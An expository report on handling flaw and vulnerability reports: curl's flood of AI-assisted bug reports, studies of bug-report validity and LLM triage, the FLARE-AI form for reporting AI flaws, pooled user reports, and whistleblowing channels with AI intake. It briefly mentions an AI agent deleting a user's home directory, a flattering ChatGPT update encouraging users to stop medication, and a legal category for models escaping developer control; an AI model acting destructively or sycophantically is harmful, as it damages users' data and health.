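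Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. He moved reporting to the code-hosting site GitHub but found it unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne in March without the rewards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all involved AI.

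Most of the improvement probably came from better AI tools rather than the end of the bounty, since people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

Better reports did not reduce the work, because a real vulnerability needs a patch and a public advisory, and someone has to work out when the bug first appeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

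The team then refused vulnerability reports for all of July, except from paying support customers. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had feared a flood of reports when reporting reopened, but in his weekly email of 8 August 2026 he counted seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. Nobody knows whether attackers found anything useful during the break.

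### Real bugs that hardly matter

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that slop had practically disappeared from curl's reports by October 2026, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty programme had found in its first six years.

AI found some important flaws. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published vulnerabilities. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours.

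In November, the same scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered that percentage somewhat.

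AI reports to curl, at least, now more often misjudge whether a bug matters than whether it exists. Many describe combinations of options that no real user would choose. Stenberg also complains that the reports are far too long, and would like a person to write a short first paragraph.

### 120,918 bug reports

Curl is only one project, and its leader is unusually vocal. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the Linux kernel and 100 other projects chosen at random from popular, active ones on GitHub. They collected everything people had filed between January 2024 and September 2026, and used a language model to pick out the 120,918 bug reports.

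The model also checked each report and its discussion for signs of AI use. It recorded whether AI had found the bug, AI had helped a person who had run into it, or the maintainers only suspected AI use. A second model repeated the classification, and three reviewers settled the disagreements. The method can detect AI only if someone mentions it or it leaves visible traces, so the "no known AI" group must include people who used AI without saying so. This probably makes the comparison less clear. People who disclose their use of AI may also be more careful than those who don't.

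The study found 3,000 reports involving AI. Their share of all bug reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The table leaves out 96 suspected cases.

| | AI found the bug | AI helped a person | No known AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 396 | 2,508 | 117,918 |
| Highly complete | 56.3% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| Confirmed as valid | 25.5% | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| No clear verdict | 62.4% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
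| Maintainer actions per report in 30 days | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Reports involving AI were more complete than other reports, even within the same project and quarter, but no more likely to be valid. Among those that got a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points per quarter, but the share with no clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026.

The odds that a report was judged valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce the bug, and 42% higher when it had helped diagnose it. AI help with writing the report had no reliable effect.

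Detail still has some value. Across all reports with a verdict, highly complete ones had 59% higher odds of being valid than moderately complete ones, and the least complete had 44% lower odds. But "valid" means a maintainer confirmed the bug. A real bug with a poor description may count as invalid because nobody could work out what the reporter meant, so part of the link may come from the need to specify the bug well enough for a maintainer to confirm it.

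Two reports from the study show that polish can be misleading. One, from an automated security tool, listed ten findings in the Browser-use project, described as already filtered for false positives. A project member replied that the findings were inaccurate. One supposed attack required control of a web address that was fixed in the code. In the other report, someone told the OpenSSL project that a check seemed to be backwards, admitted they were not an expert, and said Claude had found the problem. The maintainer apologised and promised a fix.

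Maintainers did slightly more work on reports where AI had helped a person and asked those reporters for more information, even though the reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think maintainers had to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed. When AI had found the bug by itself, fewer than a fifth of reports got any reply within 30 days. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 never got a clear verdict. That saves maintainers time, but some of those bugs were probably real.

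### Why bounty programmes reject reports

Security reports must meet a stricter standard than ordinary bug reports, because the bug must also matter to the organisation. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 9,942 public reports on HackerOne, including 1,400 that reviewers had not accepted. They sorted the reasons for rejecting reports about leaked information. Some reports described bugs that nobody could reproduce, and some repeated earlier reports. Others were accurate but concerned a system outside the programme, another company's software, intended behaviour or information that was harmless to reveal. A first-time reporter could easily make most of these mistakes in good faith.

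The researchers then asked language models to predict the reviewers' decisions from the text. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, less than the 86% it would have scored by calling every report valid. It identified only 28% of the invalid reports.

The filter did much better on reports about leaked information when it could also see up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It then caught 86% of invalid reports and accepted 89% of valid ones. If those rates held for 1,000 reports, of which 150 were valid (roughly curl's share), reviewers would have to read only about 256, but the filter would reject about 16 reports of real vulnerabilities. Newer models may do better.

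GPT-5 also misjudged reports with little text, such as those that relied on a screenshot or video. It rejected a valid report about a video that exposed someone's email address, because the description was brief and the model could not watch the video. GPT-5 corrected the mistake after it was shown a similar report, but the reporter had cited that same report.

Human reviewers may have a different bias, toward reporters with higher reputations. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputation scores.

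This is weak evidence of favouritism. The reputation scores came from public profiles, and an accepted report adds seven points, so the outcome may have caused some of the difference in reputation. Reports with similar wording can also differ in ways that matter. In the main example, two people reported the same weakness to different organisations, and the organisation that rejected the report explained that an attacker could not use the weakness to change anything sensitive.

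### What the defences do to a first-time reporter

Suppose a student notices that curl crashes when a server cuts off an upload. The crash is a real vulnerability, but she has a new account and describes it in four unclear sentences.

If curl required a working demonstration, the student would have to turn a crash she saw once into something others can repeat. This was once among the hardest parts of reporting, but Stenberg says it is now "just a prompt or two". Requiring a demonstration is fairer than requiring good prose, because a real bug is much easier to demonstrate than an imaginary one. Someone still has to run the demonstration, as the fake debugger session shows. In Liu and colleagues' study, maintainers rejected eight of 34 AI-made demonstrations, or 24%, compared with 5% of the others. The student also needs access to a good AI tool and enough knowledge to check its work.

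Requiring a minimum reputation would exclude her, since she has none. Lowering people's scores after bad reports does little to stop the worst offenders, who can open a new account. Bans fail for the same reason, and a tired maintainer who mistook her four sentences for junk could ban her. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg also tried public shaming, which helped a little, and a form asking whether people had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

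A limit on how many reports each new account can send would be much easier on the student. It wouldn't affect her, because she has only one report, and it would make mass reporting more tedious. A minimum account age, which is also on the wish list in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, would make her wait while the flaw stayed open.

A refundable deposit could deter honest people from reporting bugs, even though they are meant to get their money back. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested $10. But a sender whose reports succeed 5% of the time would expect to earn $25 per report from curl's old minimum reward of $500, so the deposit would have to exceed about $26 to make sending them unprofitable. The student cannot be sure that her crash counts as a vulnerability, and her poor write-up makes a wrongful rejection more likely, so she might well decide not to pay. Stenberg thought a fee would be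 hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

Without the bounty, she can still report a vulnerability but won't be paid for it. The July pause would have made her wait up to a month, unless she was a paying customer. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub and only the more serious ones privately, so she has to judge how severe hers is. If she isn't sure, she can use HackerOne and let the team decide, which removes most of that burden.

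Automated triage based on the text is the defence most likely to fail her without anyone noticing, because a model that handles short reports poorly would probably reject hers and no maintainer would see it.

### Reproducing the fault

The recipient's own AI could instead try to make curl crash. It would read her four sentences, set up a server that cuts off uploads, and keep the input and output of any run that failed. Ding and colleagues also favour verifying reports over detecting AI-written text, because who or what wrote a report does not show whether it is correct. Such a detector would also be useless at curl, where every recent report involves AI.

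Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of reports are valid, and that the AI reproduces 60% of the valid ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. A report it reproduces is 84% likely to be valid, however badly written. A report it fails to reproduce still has about a 7% chance of being valid, and these reports include 40% of all the real vulnerabilities. The project should move the reproduced reports to the front of the queue and respond to the others with a question, perhaps about which version the student was using, because closing them automatically would bring back the old burden.

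Some evidence from real projects suggests that AI can do the technical part. Anthropic's scanner produced 45 findings with demonstrations, and 41 of them pointed to real problems, without a user describing any of them. Finding a bug with no description should often be harder than following up a vague report. But the scanner could choose which bugs to report, while a triage system has to handle whatever people send. In the earlier tests of coding agents, vague reports led to only about half as many fixes as complete ones.

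Maintainers have started to use AI this way. Liu and colleagues found that AI was involved in 0.07% of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two thirds of these replies, and five projects produced most of the 2026 total. Reproduction and testing made up 16% of the actions in the replies, less than either investigating code or suggesting fixes. They did not measure how often the AI reached the right answer, or whether it rescued reports that a person would have dismissed. The idea is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it lowers the burden on people like the student.

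Reproducing a reported bug also has drawbacks. A stranger's demonstration may itself be an attack, so the AI has to run it on an isolated machine. Someone has to pay for the computing, which is easier for Google than for a volunteer. A successful reproduction also shows only that the reported behavior occurs, not that it is a vulnerability. Of the 41 real problems the scanner found in curl, people had to determine that 36 were not vulnerabilities.

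## Forms for reporting faults in AI systems

When someone reports a crash in curl, the maintainers can run the same version of the program and look for the cause. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot usually sees only a web page, and the company may have changed the model behind it before anyone reads the complaint. The fault also may not be a bug in the usual sense, as when a hiring tool marks down disabled applicants or a chatbot's flattery encourages a delusion.

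*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) compares 12 systems for reporting AI faults and introduces its own, called Flaw Reporting for AI. It defines a *flaw* as anything that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The 12 systems differ widely in how much they ask for. The table shows seven of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

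| Form | AI systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
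| MITRE ATLAS, run by a US nonprofit | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Anonymity matters a great deal to some people, such as an employee reporting their own company's model.

The number of fields in a form is only a rough guide to how much work it takes to fill in. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and asks for 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields and asks for nine. Describing the steps that reproduce a flaw in a single text box can take longer than choosing from ten menus.

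People also have to find the right form. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, or which one applied to their flaw. Google divides attacks through prompts into four categories but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme. Ordinary users probably find the right form no more easily than experienced researchers do.

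### What developers need to know

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter is. "Claude" alone could mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its developer interface or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. A developer who tests the wrong combination may not find the flaw. Location matters because legal duties differ between countries, and some developers wanted it so they could meet their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). But most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a text box.

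An ordinary user may not know the details requested on a fault-reporting form. Online services often don't show which version is running, and a parent worried about a homework app may know only its name. A form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also has fields for the model's release date, its level of autonomy and its connections to other tools. An investigator would want all of this, but few users could supply it.

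The company often has the missing facts in its own logs, if it can tell which conversation the report is about. Some developers asked for a way to generate a link to the session automatically, and FLARE-AI's report format has an optional field for a session identifier. This resembles Meta's promise to fill in a post's web address. A report button inside the chatbot would identify the session better than an independent website, which cannot read the company's logs, but the company would then control what happens to the report.

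### What reporters and recipients wanted

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The experts included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, and staff of incident databases, security bodies, child safety groups and bug bounty companies.

People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would discourage others from reporting, but recipients wanted complete information in fixed categories so that they could send each report to the right team. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both problems.

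Some academics objected that the form asked for things a reporter might not be able to know, such as whether training data or hidden instructions had caused the flaw. They also could not tell whether the form was meant for everyday users or experts. The designers decided to serve both but consulted only experts. Security researchers know what a model version is, so the designers could not learn from these sessions where a worried parent would give up on the form. At Facebook, by contrast, Bejar's team tested its wording with teenagers.

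### The FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two sort the report into one of four types and determine which questions follow. Someone reporting a wrong drug dose, for example, does not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. They also do not have to decide beforehand whether the problem is an "incident", a "hazard" or a "vulnerability", terms that even specialists use differently.

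The form requires six fields, though an appendix to the paper gives six to eight. They identify the reporter and the AI system, classify and describe the flaw, and record its effects and the time. Contact details are optional, and people can answer "unknown" if they are not sure which system was involved. Those who know more can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw. The form has separate questions about how serious the flaw is for one person and for society, because mild flattery may do little harm to one user but a lot of harm across millions of users.

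FLARE-AI stops reports about child sexual abuse material after the opening questions and directs people to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Child safety experts had suggested also accepting a stripped-down report that named the model without describing the material. Blocking the report is safer, but the developer doesn't get a warning through FLARE-AI.

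At the end, the reporter can download the report and choose who should receive it. The site preselects likely recipients, such as the model's developer, a security agency and an incident database. This could save a lot of work, because an attack that succeeds on one model often succeeds on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

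### Results since the launch

The site opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Reports can go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure to the affected companies.

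There appears to be no published evidence that FLARE-AI has led to more or better reports. The launch announcement gave no figures on use, and Longpre and colleagues left the effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. A useful test would compare FLARE-AI with an older form by measuring how many people finish each one and how many of their reports lead to a fix.

Making reports easier to send could also overwhelm the people who receive them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised this problem in the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Sending each report to several organisations makes the problem worse. If each team spent the 1.5 to 12 hours that curl spends on a report, a polished but false report sent to a dozen teams could take up 18 to 144 hours in total.

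Chowdhury also said that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. A US bill could help with that, but *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a voluntary programme in which developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

### Pooling short reports

FLARE-AI makes it easier to document one flaw well. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe *aggregated individual reporting*, which requires much less of each person. They first published the idea in 2025. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action without any single person having to prove that the system is at fault.

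A hospital, for instance, could collect doctors' reports of faults in an AI tool that writes up appointments. Twenty wrong prescriptions, each of which would look like a slip on its own, might show that the tool has trouble with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and the supplier.

Something similar happened by accident in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this fault was easy to demonstrate and often funny, which helped the posts spread. A dull fault that affects few people would probably get much less attention.

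Software can also search for less prominent complaints. In the Reddit posts they studied, Rowe and colleagues found harms missing from an expert list of AI risks, including grief over discontinued AI companions and unfair pay algorithms for gig workers. The people posting did not have to choose a category or know a version number. As with wrongful bans, though, the posts cannot show how common a fault is.

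### How pooling finds an affected group

A hypothetical dictation app has 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom have a Scottish accent. It badly garbles messages for 20% of the Scottish users (200 people) and 5% of everyone else (450 people). A Scottish user with a garbled message can't tell whether their accent or a cheap microphone caused the problem.

If one in ten of those affected sends a short report, the company gets 20 reports from Scottish users and 45 from the rest. Scottish users make up 10% of users but send 31% of the reports, 3.1 times their share of users. Each reporter only has to say that something went wrong and what accent they have.

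Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what follows from such a figure:

over-representation in reports = relative rate of harm × relative rate of reporting,

where both rates compare the group with the average user, and the rate of reporting means reports per person harmed. If the company is willing to assume that Scottish users report at most 25% more readily than average, they must suffer the fault at least 3.1 / 1.25, or about 2.5, times as often as the average user.

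A company that checks dozens of groups after every report will eventually see an odd cluster by luck. One of the tests in the 2025 paper deals with this by placing imaginary bets. It starts with $1 for each group and, after every report, multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x − βm).

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, m is the group's share of users, β is the degree of over-representation that would cause concern, and λ is the size of the bet. If the group's true share of reports is at most βm, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, flagging only those whose money reaches $290 keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 10%.

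The researchers tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Across all the tests and settings, flagging took between 34 and 111 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In addition, many vaccine reports come from doctors and manufacturers, who can name a diagnosis. Chatbot users would describe their problems in different ways, so someone would have to group the descriptions before counting them.

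### Where pooling fails

The dictation example gives very different results if people report at different rates or make reports up.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Reports from Scottish users | All reports | Scottish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault hits Scottish users harder, everyone reports at 10% | 20 | 65 | 31% |
| Same fault, but only 3% of affected Scottish users report | 6 | 51 | 12% |
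| Fault hits all users equally at 5%, Scottish users report at 20% | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| Fault hits all users equally at 5%, plus 15 false reports | 20 | 65 | 31% |

If few Scottish users report a fault, it almost disappears from the figures. This failure is the most worrying because a group that an app serves badly may also find its report form hard to use. If Scottish users report twice as readily as others, a fault that affects everyone equally looks like discrimination. The company cannot work out these reporting rates from the reports alone, so it has to assume them or measure them separately, perhaps by surveying users who never complained.

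The betting test protects against chance results, but it cannot detect false reports. Fifteen false reports produce the same figures as the real fault, and one person with 15 accounts could send them. When a group is flagged, the company should therefore investigate before it withdraws anything, either by checking a sample of the reports or by testing the app with Scottish speakers.

Pooling is also slow to detect harm to small groups. If only ten of the 10,000 users were Scottish, the same fault would affect two of them and probably produce no reports. Some harms are also serious enough that the developer should investigate after one well-documented report, without waiting for a pattern. For example, one Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' data found that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory.

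Raw counts can also make a widely used system look more harmful than a rarely used one simply because it has more users to complain, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. The developer knows how many people use its system, but an outside group may not. The group may also not know how many of the users are Scottish, which the calculation requires.

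Even when reports reveal a clear pattern, nothing may change. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes individual complaints to banks, which must respond to them. Academics have found patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. By contrast, FairFare, a tool that pools drivers' pay records from ride-hailing apps, helped organisers and influenced legislation.

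The two approaches would work well together. A developer could accept a sentence or two from anyone and attach the version and access route automatically. It could ask for more only when a single report is alarming or several seem to match, so most people would never see the other 24 fields.

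## Workplace whistleblowing channels with AI intake

When many people can report the same fault, each needs to write only a sentence or two. At work, though, only two or three employees may know that a manager has falsified a safety record, so each of them has to give more detail, and every detail narrows down who could have written the report.

Suppose one of a company's 2,000 employees reports anonymously that someone is falsifying the temperature records for frozen food. Anyone in the company could have written that, but an investigator would hardly know where to start. Naming the warehouse narrows the possible authors to 60, and mentioning the night shift narrows them to 12. If the reporter adds that they saw the manager change the log on 3 March, only the three people on duty that night could have written it. The investigator can now check the log, and the manager has a one in three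 chance of guessing who complained.

The reporter could instead give a safer detail, such as that the log for 3 March doesn't match the freezer's stored readings. The investigator can check that just as easily, and anyone with access to both records could have noticed it. A good interviewer would therefore ask which records show the problem before asking how the reporter knows about it.

### What three laws require

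The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), is one of the main whistleblowing laws and requires fairly little of the reporter. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and data protection, if they had reasonable grounds at the time to believe the information was true. Unsubstantiated rumours do not count, but reasonable suspicions do, including suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The directive's introductory paragraphs add that people who make an honest mistake are still protected and that a reporter's motives are irrelevant.

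Employers with 50 or more workers must set up a reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days, ask for further information where necessary and give feedback within three months. A reporter who later loses their job only has to show a court that they made a report and suffered harm at work. The employer must then prove that it had a good reason for the dismissal. Each country decides whether employers have to accept anonymous reports.

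California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority over them at the company. The National Law Review adds that employers must offer an anonymous internal process and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

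"Reasonable cause" sounds much like the European test, but the concern also has to fit a narrow category. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the protected dangers as those "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

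- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

An engineer who believes a chatbot is feeding the delusions of thousands of users, one at a time, would struggle to fit her concern into this definition. She might still have protection if she reasonably believed the company had broken a law, since California already covered that case, according to Plural Policy's digest of the bill.

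SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. A report includes the date, a short description, whether the company was using the model internally, and why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. Few people could explain that last point without reading the statute. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

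The False Claims Act is the most demanding of the three. It lets private people sue companies that defraud the US government and keep a share of any money recovered. Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules requires anyone alleging fraud to state the circumstances "with particularity", which usually means who did what, when, where and how. A court may therefore dismiss a claim from an employee who is sure that the billing is fraudulent but has never seen an invoice.

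A higher threshold makes sense for fraud complaints, which can force a company into years of litigation. The European and Californian tests determine who gets protection from retaliation, and protecting someone who turns out to be mistaken does little harm.

The accused also have a claim to detail. The European Union directive gives them the right to be heard and to see their file, and the warehouse manager can't answer an accusation with no date or place. But he could use the same details to work out who made it. The directive therefore restricts the reporter's identity, and any information that could reveal it, to authorised staff. It allows an exception when the law makes disclosure necessary, for example to protect the accused's defence, but the reporter must normally be told first.

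### What successful whistleblowers knew

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 1978 to 2020, picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. They did not have to know every detail, such as the exact sum involved in a fraud.

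The published findings describe people's knowledge and position but do not tabulate the documents they handed over. They also cover only well-known people who succeeded, so they cannot show how much a person needs to know.

Persistence mattered too. Half of the 30 whistleblowers went first to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the number is low partly because of how they chose the cases, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

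They also recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people on whether they have reasonable cause before they report. This advice would help the engineer with the chatbot more than a longer form would, because her difficulty is with the legal category rather than the facts.

### 2.37 million reports

Ordinary workplace reports are much more often anonymous. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. The median *substantiation rate*, the share of investigated reports that the employer found wholly or partly correct, was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones.

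Anonymous reporters tend to report different things from named reporters, so a lower substantiation rate does not by itself show that they are less truthful. For data privacy, 8% of reports were anonymous and employers substantiated 74% of all reports. For discrimination, 40% were anonymous and employers substantiated 32% of all reports. The table shows 1,000 reports of each type, assuming that anonymity does not affect the outcome within a type.

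| | Data privacy | Discrimination | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reports | 920 | 600 | 1,520 |
| Named reports substantiated | 681 (74%) | 192 (32%) | 873 (57%) |
| Anonymous reports | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Anonymous reports substantiated | 59 (74%) | 128 (32%) | 187 (39%) |

The example produces a gap of 18 percentage points even though anonymous reporters are exactly as reliable as named ones. These two types contrast unusually strongly, so the example does not show how much of the real gap has this cause.

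The substantiation rate also leaves out every report that the employer closed for "insufficient information", meaning that the reporter did not specify enough. Suppose an employer receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 40 for this reason, and substantiates 34% of the other 60. Only about 20 of the 100 reporters get a finding in their favour, but the published rate is 34%.

Employers decide these cases themselves, which matters most for complaints of retaliation. They substantiated only 16% of those. Many of the complaints may have been wrong, but retaliation is hard to prove, and employers have an obvious reason not to find themselves guilty of it. A European court would start by presuming that the employer had retaliated.

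NAVEX sells reporting and investigation software, and the data come from its customers. It left out organisations with fewer than ten reports, and 82% of the reports came from North America, so the figures are weak evidence about workplaces with no channel or one that nobody trusts. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in concluding that online reporting works well. Its figures support a limited version of that claim. The median substantiation rate was 39% for web reports and 33% for telephone reports, although web reports were more often anonymous. Reports through other channels, mostly in person, had the highest rate, at 60%. A manager who hears a concern in person can ask about it immediately, though people may also prefer to raise the clearest cases that way.

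Even the lower rates are high enough to justify a first look. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a report is worth checking when it has more than a 10% chance of being true. Anonymous reports are well above that threshold at 34%, and they would still be above it, at 20%, if every report with insufficient information were false.

*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, similarly recommends taking even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can bring in investigators. Under a US Justice Department programme, a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint may benefit from a presumption against prosecution. Employees can earn a reward only for information the department doesn't already have, so they have a reason to skip the company's channel if it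 looks slow or demanding.

In 2025, the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28, and anonymous cases took a few days longer than named ones. Investigators also have trouble asking anonymous reporters for missing details. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, up from 26% the year before. The other 69% never saw any questions investigators posted for them. This is the best argument for asking questions during the first conversation, as AI intake is meant to do.

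### What AI does with a report

NAVEX's *Where AI fits in whistleblowing and incident management* describes an interview that adapts its questions to the concern. AI can then summarise the case, suggest a category, translate messages and flag cases that may be related. Investigators check the output and make all the decisions.

Other vendors sell similar tools. EthicsPortal's *Whistleblower reports do not belong inside an LLM* quotes what seven of them, including NAVEX, advertised in May 2026. EthicsPortal sells competing software without AI, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these features.

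- SpeakUp, Whispli and FaceUp offered AI agents that interview people by voice. FaceUp also offered a human operator and an automated call with a fixed script.
- Ethicontrol sold an intake agent for WhatsApp and the web, on a plan starting at €174 a month.
- EQS offered transcription and summaries in over 80 languages, and suggested categories and priorities based on past cases.
- Whistlelink generated short case summaries.

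Employees could specify less if the AI proposed a category from their description and an investigator corrected any mistakes. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, and an employee shouldn't have to know whether a manager's payment to his brother's company is a conflict of interest or bribery.

Some organisations also receive more tips than their staff can read. Beri and Baker report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, so each would have at least about 500 tips a year to assess.

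None of the seven vendors advertises AI that dismisses a report by itself, and no known workplace channel works this way. But sorting can have a similar effect. A low-priority report may wait for weeks, and an investigator who reads only the summary may miss a crucial sentence. EthicsPortal argues that summaries and priorities already count as automated decisions under EU data protection law. That seems a stretch for a summary that someone checks against the original, but more plausible for a priority score that nobody reviews.

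A system that learns priorities from past cases could also rank anonymous reports lower because employers substantiate them less often, even if the difference comes from the kinds of complaint people make anonymously. The lower ranking would then make those reports less likely to succeed. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding from the system whether a report is anonymous.

AI does not necessarily save time either. NAVEX suggests that AI tools may have contributed to the slower closing times in 2025, because people have to check the automated analysis. This is only a guess, but it is notable because NAVEX sells such tools.

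### Whether people say more to an AI interviewer

EthicsPortal quotes two sellers on their own products. Whispli promises "clearer, more complete" reports, and FaceUp says its agent follows up to capture complete and accurate information. NAVEX describes its own interview without giving figures on how many people finish it or how their reports compare with those from a form.

There is little independent evidence, and the closest study is of universities. In *Improving Emotional Support Delivery in Text-Based Community Safety Reporting*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,239 text conversations from 2018 and 2019 between people reporting safety problems and human dispatchers at 130 institutions. The odds that a dispatcher offered emotional support were about a third lower when the reporter was anonymous, after allowing for the type of incident and the time of day.

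Liu and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may doubt a report because they can see that the reporter is anonymous. They did not measure what the dispatchers believed, and it may simply be harder to comfort someone whose name you don't know. The possibility is still worth guarding against, because a channel can easily hide whether a reporter is anonymous from whoever makes the first assessment.

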